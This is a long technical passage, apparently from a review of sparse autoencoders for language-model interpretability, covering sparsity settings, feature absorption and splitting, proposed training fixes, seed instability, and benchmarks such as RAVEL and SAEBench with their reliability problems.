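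More latents may not mean more features either. After their circle experiment, Michaud and colleagues ran a large-scale simulation with one common feature and many simple ones. The common feature had a shape that let every extra latent reduce the loss slightly. In the worst case, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to that one shape. The researchers could not determine whether real autoencoders behave this way.

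### When L0 is wrong

A low L0 can change the directions the autoencoder learns, which is a more serious problem for steering than a missing feature. Suppose feature A contributes (1, 0) to an activation and feature B contributes (0, 1). Half the time A appears alone, and half the time both appear, but the autoencoder can use only one latent. A latent that always outputs (1, 0) leaves squared errors of 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. A latent that always outputs (1, 0.5) leaves a squared error of 0.25 in both cases. The mixed latent reconstructs better, but steering with it raises B by half as much as A.

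Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that training produces such mixtures. They built artificial activations from five features at right angles, with an average of two active at a time. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. They then initialized another autoencoder with the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the shared feature. When the shared feature tended to be absent while the others were present, they picked up a negative component instead. Most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together, so a latent for French poetry could contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

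In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were active. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true directions had 4.88. On a frontier plot, the correct autoencoder would therefore have looked worse than the incorrect trained one. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. Autoencoders that started with too high an L0 recovered when the researchers lowered it to 11 during training, but those that started too low kept many wrong directions even after the L0 was corrected.

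The right L0 for a real model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors, since latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a handful of latents can predict labelled properties of text, also worked best near an L0 of 200. Many of the public autoencoders they checked had an L0 below 100.

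This is good evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but weaker evidence for any particular value. The cosine curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. At an L0 of 750, they saw signs that the setting was too high for some latents and too low for others. The measure also works best if the model's directions are close to perpendicular. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that appeared together ended up with similar directions when the network had too few dimensions, and a correct dictionary would reproduce those high cosines.

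Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixed latents help explain the disappointing steering results Wu and colleagues reported. However, Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering.

### Gemma Scope and its successor

Few researchers train large autoencoders themselves, so the L0 values in public collections shape much of the work on steering. Gemma Scope, from August 2024, supplied JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which Google DeepMind announced that December, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

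*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for three places in every layer, including the residual stream. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100. At four layers of each model, the options also include targets of 10, 50 and 150 and, on the residual stream, up to a million latents. The sparsity penalty grows with the square of the distance between L0 and its target, so it discourages values that are too low as well as too high. A second penalty eliminated latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Training also used the Matryoshka method, in which the first part of the list of latents must reconstruct the activation by itself, as must each of several longer parts. This encourages broad features early in the list and specific ones later.

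McDougall and colleagues found that inserting reconstructions raised the model's loss more in the residual stream than at the other two sites, although the unexplained variance was roughly the same at all three. Measuring only explained variance would have missed this difference. They fine-tuned a few of the autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

Reconstruction improved with more latents and a higher L0, with no significant effect on interpretability scores. However, the paper states that researchers do not agree on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality. Every target L0 in the suite is below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for Gemma 2 2B, although the right value may differ for other models. The interpretability scores cannot show whether these targets are too low. They test whether a language model can predict from a description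 which texts activate a latent, so they evaluate the encoder's activations but not the decoder vector that steering adds.

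## Whether the learned latents are the model's own features

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder doesn't measure whether its latents match the language model's features. A dictionary with one latent for each feature has a low loss, but other dictionaries can have a lower one. Researchers have described four kinds of mismatch that result, called splitting, absorption, composition and hedging. Each changes the effect of steering with a latent.

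### Splitting

Splitting occurs when a smaller autoencoder represents a feature with one latent and a larger autoencoder divides it among several. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a case in one of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, where one latent activates on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with an uppercase "L".

Splitting a general feature into narrower ones reduces the number of latents active on each token. A general "starts with L" latent and a separate latent for upper or lower case would both be active on the same token, whereas a single latent for "starts with uppercase L" or "starts with lowercase L" can represent both the letter and its case. Sometimes the general concept has no latent. Martin-Linares and Ling give the example of an autoencoder with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but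 none for punctuation in general.

Setting the lowercase latent to zero leaves the uppercase tokens unchanged, so a researcher has to find both latents to remove the concept. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because split latents are easy to identify. They used sparse probing and counted a split whenever adding one more latent raised the F1 score by over 0.03. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases.) Sparser autoencoders had more splits.

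### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still exists and appears to work. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a latent for female names that stops activating on "Lily". Suppose every female name contributes (1, 0) to the activation and "Lily" contributes an extra (0, 1), so the activation for "Lily" is (1, 1). In the intended dictionary, the female-name latent has the decoder vector (1, 0), the Lily latent has (0, 1), and both are active on "Lily".

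The Lily latent could instead have the decoder vector (0.71, 0.71), which contains both directions. At a value of 1.41, it reconstructs (1, 1) by itself, so the female-name latent must be off for "Lily". Giving the female-name latent encoder weights of (1, −1) achieves this, since its value is then 1 for other female names and 0 for "Lily".

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second needs one latent for "Lily" where the first needs two. That lowers an L0 penalty, and in a TopK autoencoder it frees a place for another latent. The L1 penalty also falls, from 2 to 1.41. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that L1 and TopK both favour absorption when the reconstruction is equally good. Even partial absorption lowers the L1 penalty, because √(a² + b²) is smaller than a + b.

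If "Lily" makes up 20 per cent of female-name tokens, the general female-name latent misses 20 per cent of its cases. Clamping it to zero removes the female direction from the other 80 per cent but changes nothing on "Lily", where the latent is already at zero. Clamping the Lily latent to zero removes both the Lily concept and the female-name concept. Adding the Lily latent's vector to other text at a strength of 10 raises the reading for female names by 7.

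Amplifying the general latent causes fewer problems, because its decoder vector is still the pure female direction. Clamping it to 5 brings the reading to 5 on most female names and to 6 on "Lily", where the absorbed part is still present. Absorption therefore harms detection and removal more than it harms steering towards the general concept.

Chanin and colleagues produced the same pattern by training an autoencoder with four latents on artificial activations built from four features at right angles to each other. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then made the second feature, present in 5 per cent of activations, appear only with the first, present in 25 per cent. The first latent stopped activating when both features were present, and the second latent's decoder vector became a mixture of the two. The other two latents remained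 correct.

They also traced a case in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent activated on most tokens that start with "S" (F1 score of 0.81) but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they removed the probe direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model's knowledge of the first letter had therefore passed through a latent that seemed to represent only a word.

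### How often absorption happens

The absorption rate measures this on the first-letter task, where the correct answers are known. Chanin and colleagues take the tokens that a linear probe classifies correctly for a given letter and keep those on which none of the main latents for that letter activates. They then ablate each of the latents that do activate on these tokens. They count a token as absorbed if ablating one latent reduces the model's preference for the correct letter by at least 1.0 more than ablating any other, and if that latent's cosine similarity with the probe exceeds 0.025.

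absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe classifies correctly

They chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, and think the result is probably an underestimate because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent activates only weakly. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate rose with more latents and with greater sparsity.

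Jin and colleagues recently measured this rate with SAEBench's version of the test. SAEBench is a suite of benchmarks for autoencoders. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 100. The rate at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B averaged 19 per cent over five runs. At layer 20 it was 15 per cent in Llama 3 8B but only 0.7 per cent in Qwen3 8B, so the rate in one model is a poor guide to the rate in another. All these figures come from spelling tasks, and the rates for concepts such as honesty or anger could be quite different.

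### Composition and hedging

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, as "Lily" implies a female name. Composition, as in the single latent for "red triangle", can happen whenever two independent features often appear together. Steering with such a latent changes both features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such mixtures by training a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. This "meta-SAE" breaks a latent into simpler parts. In one example from earlier work, a latent for Einstein divided into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The Einstein latent could still be one of the model's own features. A model that can answer questions about Einstein may well represent him as a unit, in a direction that overlaps with those for Germans and physicists.

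Hedging comes from the reconstruction term rather than the sparsity penalty. It occurs when an autoencoder has fewer latents than the model has features and some of those features are correlated. If feature B has no latent but often accompanies feature A, A's latent picks up some of B because this reduces the average reconstruction error. The same thing happens when L0 is too low. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) think both conditions almost certainly hold for autoencoders trained on language models.

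Using fewer latents in the autoencoder reduces absorption but worsens hedging, and using more does the reverse.

### Three proposed repairs

Matryoshka autoencoders, the kind in Gemma Scope 2, make absorption costly because their extra reconstructions can't use the specific latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the errors of the reconstructions ĥₘ from the first m latents, for several values of m:

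loss = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Suppose the female-name latent is in the first group and the Lily latent is in a later one. If the female-name latent is off for "Lily", the first reconstruction lacks the female direction and its error rises. Training therefore favors a female-name latent that fires on every female name, including "Lily".

The extra reconstructions need more computation, and Martin-Linares and Ling note that redundant and composed latents remain. The first group of latents is also a narrow autoencoder, so hedging can occur there. The *Feature Hedging* paper proposes a modified Matryoshka design based on its analysis.

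Consistency regularisation, or C²R, keeps the ordinary autoencoder and adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens. For each latent, Jin and colleagues find the other latent with the most similar decoder vector. They take the L2 norm of each latent's activations, add the two norms, and multiply the sum by the squared cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors.

In a batch of 100 female names, 20 of them "Lily", the ordinary L1 penalty is 120 for the intended dictionary and about 108 for the absorbing one, so it favors the absorbing one. The new sum, before weighting, is √100 + √20 ≈ 14.5 for the intended dictionary and √80 + √40 ≈ 15.3 for the absorbing one, which reverses the preference. The weighting strengthens the effect here because the intended vectors are at right angles and incur no penalty.

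The proof that C²R discourages absorption holds only under a condition on the relative strengths of the two features. Jin and colleagues checked this condition in trained autoencoders and found that 88.1 per cent of absorbing pairs met it. They also warn that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. This matters if a model represents related concepts with similar directions, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did when they had too few dimensions.

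The table gives their results, with a further comparison to OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder vectors directly, whatever their activations. The "overlap" column shows the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour, which they use to measure composition. "Output preserved" is 1 when the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged and 0 when it is no better than zeroing the activation. These two columns and the first show averages over five runs on Gemma 2 2B.

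| Design | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Overlap | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

Matryoshka had the least absorption in both models, although the paper claims in places that C²R did. C²R had the least overlap and preserved the output best. The differences in the last column look tiny because the comparison with a zeroed activation compresses them, as it does for loss recovered. The remaining disturbance was about 6 per cent larger for Matryoshka than for BatchTopK. The evidence that C²R reduces splitting is weaker. C²R used 1.04 latents per letter on average in Gemma, against 1.10 for BatchTopK, but the confidence intervals overlap, and all four designs scored the same in Qwen3 8B.

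Tree-structured autoencoders build the hierarchy into the encoder. Cao and colleagues assign latents to parents and set a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. If the Lily latent's parent is the female-name latent, Lily can be active only when its parent is. A Matryoshka-style loss trains the parents to reconstruct the activation without their children, and training periodically moves inactive children to other parents.

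The activation rule alone doesn't guarantee a meaningful hierarchy. In one tree, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" also activated weakly and spuriously on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" qualified as its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both decoder vectors to align with a probe for the child concept. On the 2019 model GPT-2 small, the tree design roughly matched Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, did slightly worse on composition, and reconstructed the activations better. But it had many more dead latents, and some of its parent-child pairs still failed the alignment test.

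### Different seeds and different sizes

Removing absorption wouldn't guarantee that training finds the same latents each time. An autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data and changed only the seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on one feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect in three language models, on two datasets and with several autoencoder designs. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders trained with L1, even at the same sparsity, so a design that reconstructs better can be less repeatable.

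*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that stable latents, which recur from seed to seed, carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare details of wording. But the paper also reports that, as a group, they lie in subspaces, such as planes, that do recur. This could happen if, for example, two autoencoders divided the circle that Michaud and colleagues studied into arcs at different places, and so learned different latents in the same plane. For features like this, a researcher might be able to reproduce an intervention on the whole plane but not one on a single latent.

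Martin-Linares and Ling tried to extract a set of latents that stays useful from one training run to the next. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 per cent of the estimated influence on next-word predictions, and restarted training with that set. They selected only from the first group of latents and those already kept. After seven cycles, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. Each restart copied and froze the encoder weights of the selected latents, so the result shows that those weights remained useful, but not that independent runs would learn them again.

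Leask and colleagues concluded that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce a canonical set of latents, meaning one set of basic units that serves every purpose. If there were one correct set, a larger autoencoder might be expected to keep the latents of a smaller one and add those the smaller one lacked. They compared autoencoders of different sizes by a method they call stitching, and found that some latents in the larger autoencoder were new while others were similar to latents in the smaller one. The meta-SAEs added evidence that individual latents could be divided further. They regard dictionary size as a subjective choice and are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

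Geometry also limits what adding latents can achieve. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a group of ReLU latents can all be active on exactly the examples that make up a concept. No group can do this if an example outside the concept is a weighted average of examples inside it. Some specific concepts therefore can't be separated from the rest of their parent concept, however many latents the autoencoder has.

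### When two latents count as the same

A figure such as 30 per cent depends on the rule for matching latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three rules. One takes the cosine between the decoder vectors. Another asks whether the latents are active on the same tokens:

activation similarity = E[zᵢzⱼ] / √(E[zᵢ²] E[zⱼ²])

where E is the average over text. The third compares the changes in the model's output when each latent is removed.

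Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely. If two latents have the same decoder vector but one is active only on uppercase tokens and the other only on lowercase, their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. If two latents are always active together, in proportion, but have orthogonal decoder vectors, their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that both extremes are possible even when the reconstruction is perfect.

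Absorption gives an intermediate case. The female-name latent that misses "Lily" and a complete one from another seed have identical decoder vectors, but if "Lily" makes up 20 per cent of the female-name tokens, their activation similarity is √0.8, or about 0.89. They would count as the same latent at a threshold of 0.85 but not at 0.9. Which similarity measure to use depends on the intervention. Adding either decoder vector at a fixed strength has the same effect on the model, so decoder similarity is enough for that kind of steering. The effect of clamping a latent to zero also depends on where the latent is active, so activation similarity matters too.

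Suvorikova and colleagues calculate how much of each latent's energy, its mean squared activation, corresponds to each latent in another autoencoder, instead of giving a yes-or-no match. In a very small model trained on children's stories, two latents from different seeds both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The second latent matched 98.75 per cent of the first's energy, but that shared part made up only 54.76 per cent of the second's, so the second latent covered more than the first. A single similarity score would not show this difference.

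They also examined which latents account for the differences between seeds in GPT-2 small and two other small models. The weakest latents, which together held 10 per cent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the mismatch, while the strongest, which together held half the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 per cent. This agrees with the finding that unstable latents contribute little individually, though nobody has repeated the energy analysis on a large model.

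### Whether a dictionary has to be unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of latents is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the model's features. This is a reasonable defence of steering with autoencoders, because a researcher who wants to change a behaviour needs a vector that has the intended effect and few others. If a latent supplies such a vector, it works just as well even if training with another random seed would have divided the space differently.

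The defence doesn't cover stronger claims. If no latent matches a concept, that is not evidence that the model lacks the concept, since the autoencoder may have split or absorbed it. Setting a latent to zero doesn't show that the concept is gone. Chanin and colleagues especially worry about using latents to monitor bias or deceptive behaviour, because a latent that appears to track the behaviour may fail on arbitrary cases.

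A successful steering result also applies, at first, to only one latent in one trained autoencoder. A researcher who trains another autoencoder with a new seed must find a corresponding latent before repeating the experiment, and there may not be one. Repeating the intervention with autoencoders trained from several seeds would show how much of the effect depends on the particular autoencoder.

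## Testing whether one feature can be changed alone

To test whether an intervention leaves other concepts alone, researchers ask a model several questions about the same subject, make a change that should affect only one answer, and count how many of the others change too.

### Moving Paris to Japan

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. For each model, they generally kept only the prompts it already answered correctly.

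The intervention copies part of an activation from one prompt to another. The model reads "Tokyo is a large city", and the researchers record the value of the feature that supposedly represents the country. They then give the model "Paris is in the country of" and insert the recorded value at the last token of "Paris". If the feature encodes the country, the model should answer "Japan". When they insert the same value at "Paris" in "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French".

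RAVEL inserts values taken from real prompts, so it tests a feature only within its natural range. A good RAVEL score therefore doesn't guarantee isolation under stronger steering, such as the Golden Gate demonstration, which set a feature to ten times its natural maximum.

The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the second city's value. The Isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is their average:

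Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

Suppose inserting Tokyo's country value changes the country answer on 70 per cent of prompts, while the language answer stays the same on 40 per cent of its prompts and the continent answer on 80 per cent. Cause is then 0.7, Isolation is 0.6 and Disentangle is 0.65.

That is less impressive than it looks, because leaving the activation alone scores about 0.5. No country answer changes, so Cause is 0, and every other answer stays the same, so Isolation is 1. Huang and colleagues tested the opposite extreme by replacing the whole activation. The table gives this and their other results for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, as percentages.

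| What the intervention replaces | New entities | New prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons (DBM) | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, trained for isolation too (MDBM) | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| A learned subspace (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
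| A learned subspace, trained for isolation too (MDAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a small set of directions along which swapping values produces the second city's answer. The multi-task version, MDAS, also penalises changes to the other answers. It scored best, partly because its training objective closely matches the test, although the test used cities or wordings absent from its training data.

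The autoencoder scored slightly below 50 per cent, which is the score for doing nothing. It was an early ReLU design with about 16,000 latents, trained without examples of the desired answers. The researchers also inserted its reconstruction without adding back the error, and that omission alone could change answers.

Even MDAS could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests the difficulty lies in how the model stores these facts. A perfect score may not be desirable. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, a consistent model should also place it in Asia, but RAVEL counts the change of continent as a failure of isolation. The same problem arises with a vector for "dog" that leaves "animal" unchanged.

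### Changing the answer through an unused pathway

An intervention can change only the answer it targets without changing the feature that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping values in a subspace can activate a dormant pathway that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour on the task.

A two-number activation shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number is −2 for French cities and 2 for Japanese ones, but later layers don't use it. The second number is 0 for every city, but raising it to 2 would make the model answer "Japan". Copying either number from Tokyo's activation to Paris's has no effect on the answer, because later layers don't use the first and the second is 0 for both cities.

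We now copy the reading along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from Tokyo to Paris. Paris, at (−2, 0), has a reading of −1.41, and Tokyo, at (2, 0), has a reading of 1.41. Raising the reading for Paris by 2.83 moves the activation to (0, 2), and the model answers "Japan". The two readings differ only because the cities' first numbers differ, but copying along the diagonal also changes the second number, which is normally inactive.

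This intervention would get a perfect Cause score, and a perfect Isolation score too if the second number affected no other answers. DAS could find such a diagonal because it searches for any subspace that produces the required answers. In this case, testing the two components separately exposes the problem, since neither works alone. Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers need further evidence that the model itself uses the subspace, not that swapping subspaces is useless for interpretability. Someone who only wants to change the model's answer may not need that evidence.

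### SAEBench

RAVEL compares methods on one kind of task. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes it among eight measures for comparing autoencoders. Four of these change latents and measure the consequences: RAVEL, unlearning, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The other four involve no steering: loss recovered at a given L0, sparse probing, the absorption rate and interpretability scores.

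The unlearning test is the closest to ordinary steering. It clamps latents associated with biology to negative values whenever they activate, then measures how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology. A setting counts only if the model still correctly answers more than 99 per cent of the questions on unrelated subjects, such as geography, that it could reliably answer before the clamping.

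Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The researchers set the latents most closely linked to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of people:

SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the classifier's accuracy before and after the change, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If accuracy rises from 65 to 80 per cent and the ideal is 95, the score is 0.5.

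Targeted probe perturbation, or TPP, uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as dentist, architect and attorney. The researchers zero the latents most important for one class and compare the damage:

TPP = average accuracy lost by the targeted classifier − average accuracy lost by the others

If zeroing the dentist latents costs the dentist classifier 30 percentage points and the others 5, the score is 0.25.

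Zeroing is a demanding test because a concept disappears only when researchers have found all the latents that carry it, whereas amplifying a few latents may be enough to change behaviour. But SCR and TPP measure only what classifiers can detect in the altered activations. They don't run the rest of the language model, so they can't show whether its answers would change.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They used seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing, which changes the sparsity penalty during training. The autoencoders had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

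Better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably predict better results on the other measures. At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, but they scored best on RAVEL, SCR, TPP, absorption and sparse probing. As the number of latents grew, SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Matryoshka had no SCR advantage in Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

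The best L0 also depended on the measure. Scores on RAVEL and TPP were best at values above 400, far higher than any target in Gemma Scope 2. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse codes force several concepts into one latent, which is consistent with the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso produced in artificial data. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all the measures.

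David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later found serious faults in two of these tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The TPP score with 50 latents zeroed averaged 0.094, but a difference between two single runs had to reach 0.083 to be reliable. For RAVEL's Disentangle score, which averaged 0.706, a difference of 0.004 was enough.

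Chanin also tracked the scores while new autoencoders trained. With 500 latents zeroed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. He recommends that researchers stop using either test. His findings weaken part of the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, though the autoencoders' results on RAVEL and absorption do not depend on SCR or TPP. When Chanin compared four closely related Matryoshka variants, RAVEL's Disentangle score was one of seven measures, out of 34, on which the variants differed by more than training noise.

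### Tests with known answers

A low isolation score on a real model is hard to interpret, because the model may not store the concepts separately. One way around this is to choose a task simple enough to build a good dictionary by hand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) does this for a grammatical task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". Each such sentence has three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which the names appear.

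Their dictionary has one feature for each possible value of each attribute. It approximated the activations well with as few as three active features, and replacing a single feature was enough to edit any one attribute precisely. Attributes can therefore be edited in isolation, at least on this task, so an autoencoder's failure to do so here can't be attributed to the model. However, the method needs detailed knowledge of the task, so it would be difficult to extend to honesty or anger.

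Board games are another source of known answers, since the position of every piece is known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* evaluated autoencoders on models that play chess and Othello by comparing the autoencoders' latents with properties of the board. Researchers can't apply its measures directly to language because they have no equivalent of the board there.

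Researchers can check every direction when they use artificial activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

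In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. So an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while recovering very few of the directions a researcher might want to change.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be even harder, because real features are correlated. But their artificial data also had unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. With 20 features of strength one active in 100 dimensions, the reading of an absent feature varies by about √20/√100, or 0.45. With 100 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it varies by about 0.21. The failure rate in the artificial data may therefore overstate the rate in a language model,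 although TopK's success shows that the directions were learnable.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger artificial test in which the features are correlated and hierarchical. Chanin used its standard version, which has 16,384 features, to check SAEBench's scores against the true features. He trained 35 autoencoders and built an ideal one directly from the first 4,096 true features. With ten latents zeroed, the ideal autoencoder scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 zeroed, autoencoders whose directions were closer to the true features tended to get lower SCR scores (a rank correlation of −0.64). TPP scores with ten latents had almost no correlation with closeness to the true features.

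Sparse probing did better, with correlations of up to 0.87, but it could not distinguish good autoencoders from very good ones because nearly all of them scored above 99 per cent on single features. Chanin could not check RAVEL this way because RAVEL needs a real language model that answers questions. RAVEL's scores are repeatable, but this does not show that they track the quality of the learned directions.

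### Random models and random dictionaries

A score that measures what a model has learned should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it. They then measured how well a language model could use the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent.

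In many settings, random models scored close to trained ones, especially among larger models. Such a score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the model learned. But latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while latents from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models, even though the average score does not show it.

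Other measures distinguish the trained model from the random one more clearly. In a similar comparison on Pythia-1B, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR. The random model scored higher on TPP, but its classifiers started from a lower accuracy, so that comparison is unreliable.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the decoder vectors at random values and trained the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder weights instead. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder vectors could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.73 on RAVEL against 0.72.

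That figure comes from the soft-frozen version, whose vectors are not very random after training. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In 2,304 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training could raise its cosine with that feature from near zero to about 0.6. The soft-frozen result shows that an autoencoder can do well on RAVEL without moving far from its starting point, but it doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

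The versions with strictly frozen parts are a better test. On Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL with a frozen random decoder and 0.63 with a frozen encoder, while the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so the fully trained version improves on that baseline by about 0.23, substantially more than the 0.07 to 0.12 improvement with a random decoder.

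Random directions score above 0.5, which is still surprising. SAEBench's version of RAVEL trains a mask on 7,000 examples to select which latents to swap, optimizing for both Cause and Isolation. With about 74,000 latents to choose from, training may find a useful combination even among random vectors, so part of the score probably comes from the selection procedure. Directions learned with full supervision scored 0.87 on the same test, well above the best autoencoders.

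### DeepMind's negative results

In a 2025 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks, meaning practical uses of the latents, and announced that they were giving autoencoder research a lower priority. They had tried to use latents as probes for detection on a safety-related task. According to Chanin, the outcome agreed with earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which ordinary logistic regression beat probes built from autoencoder latents. That held when training data were scarce, labels were noisy, or the test data differed from the training data.

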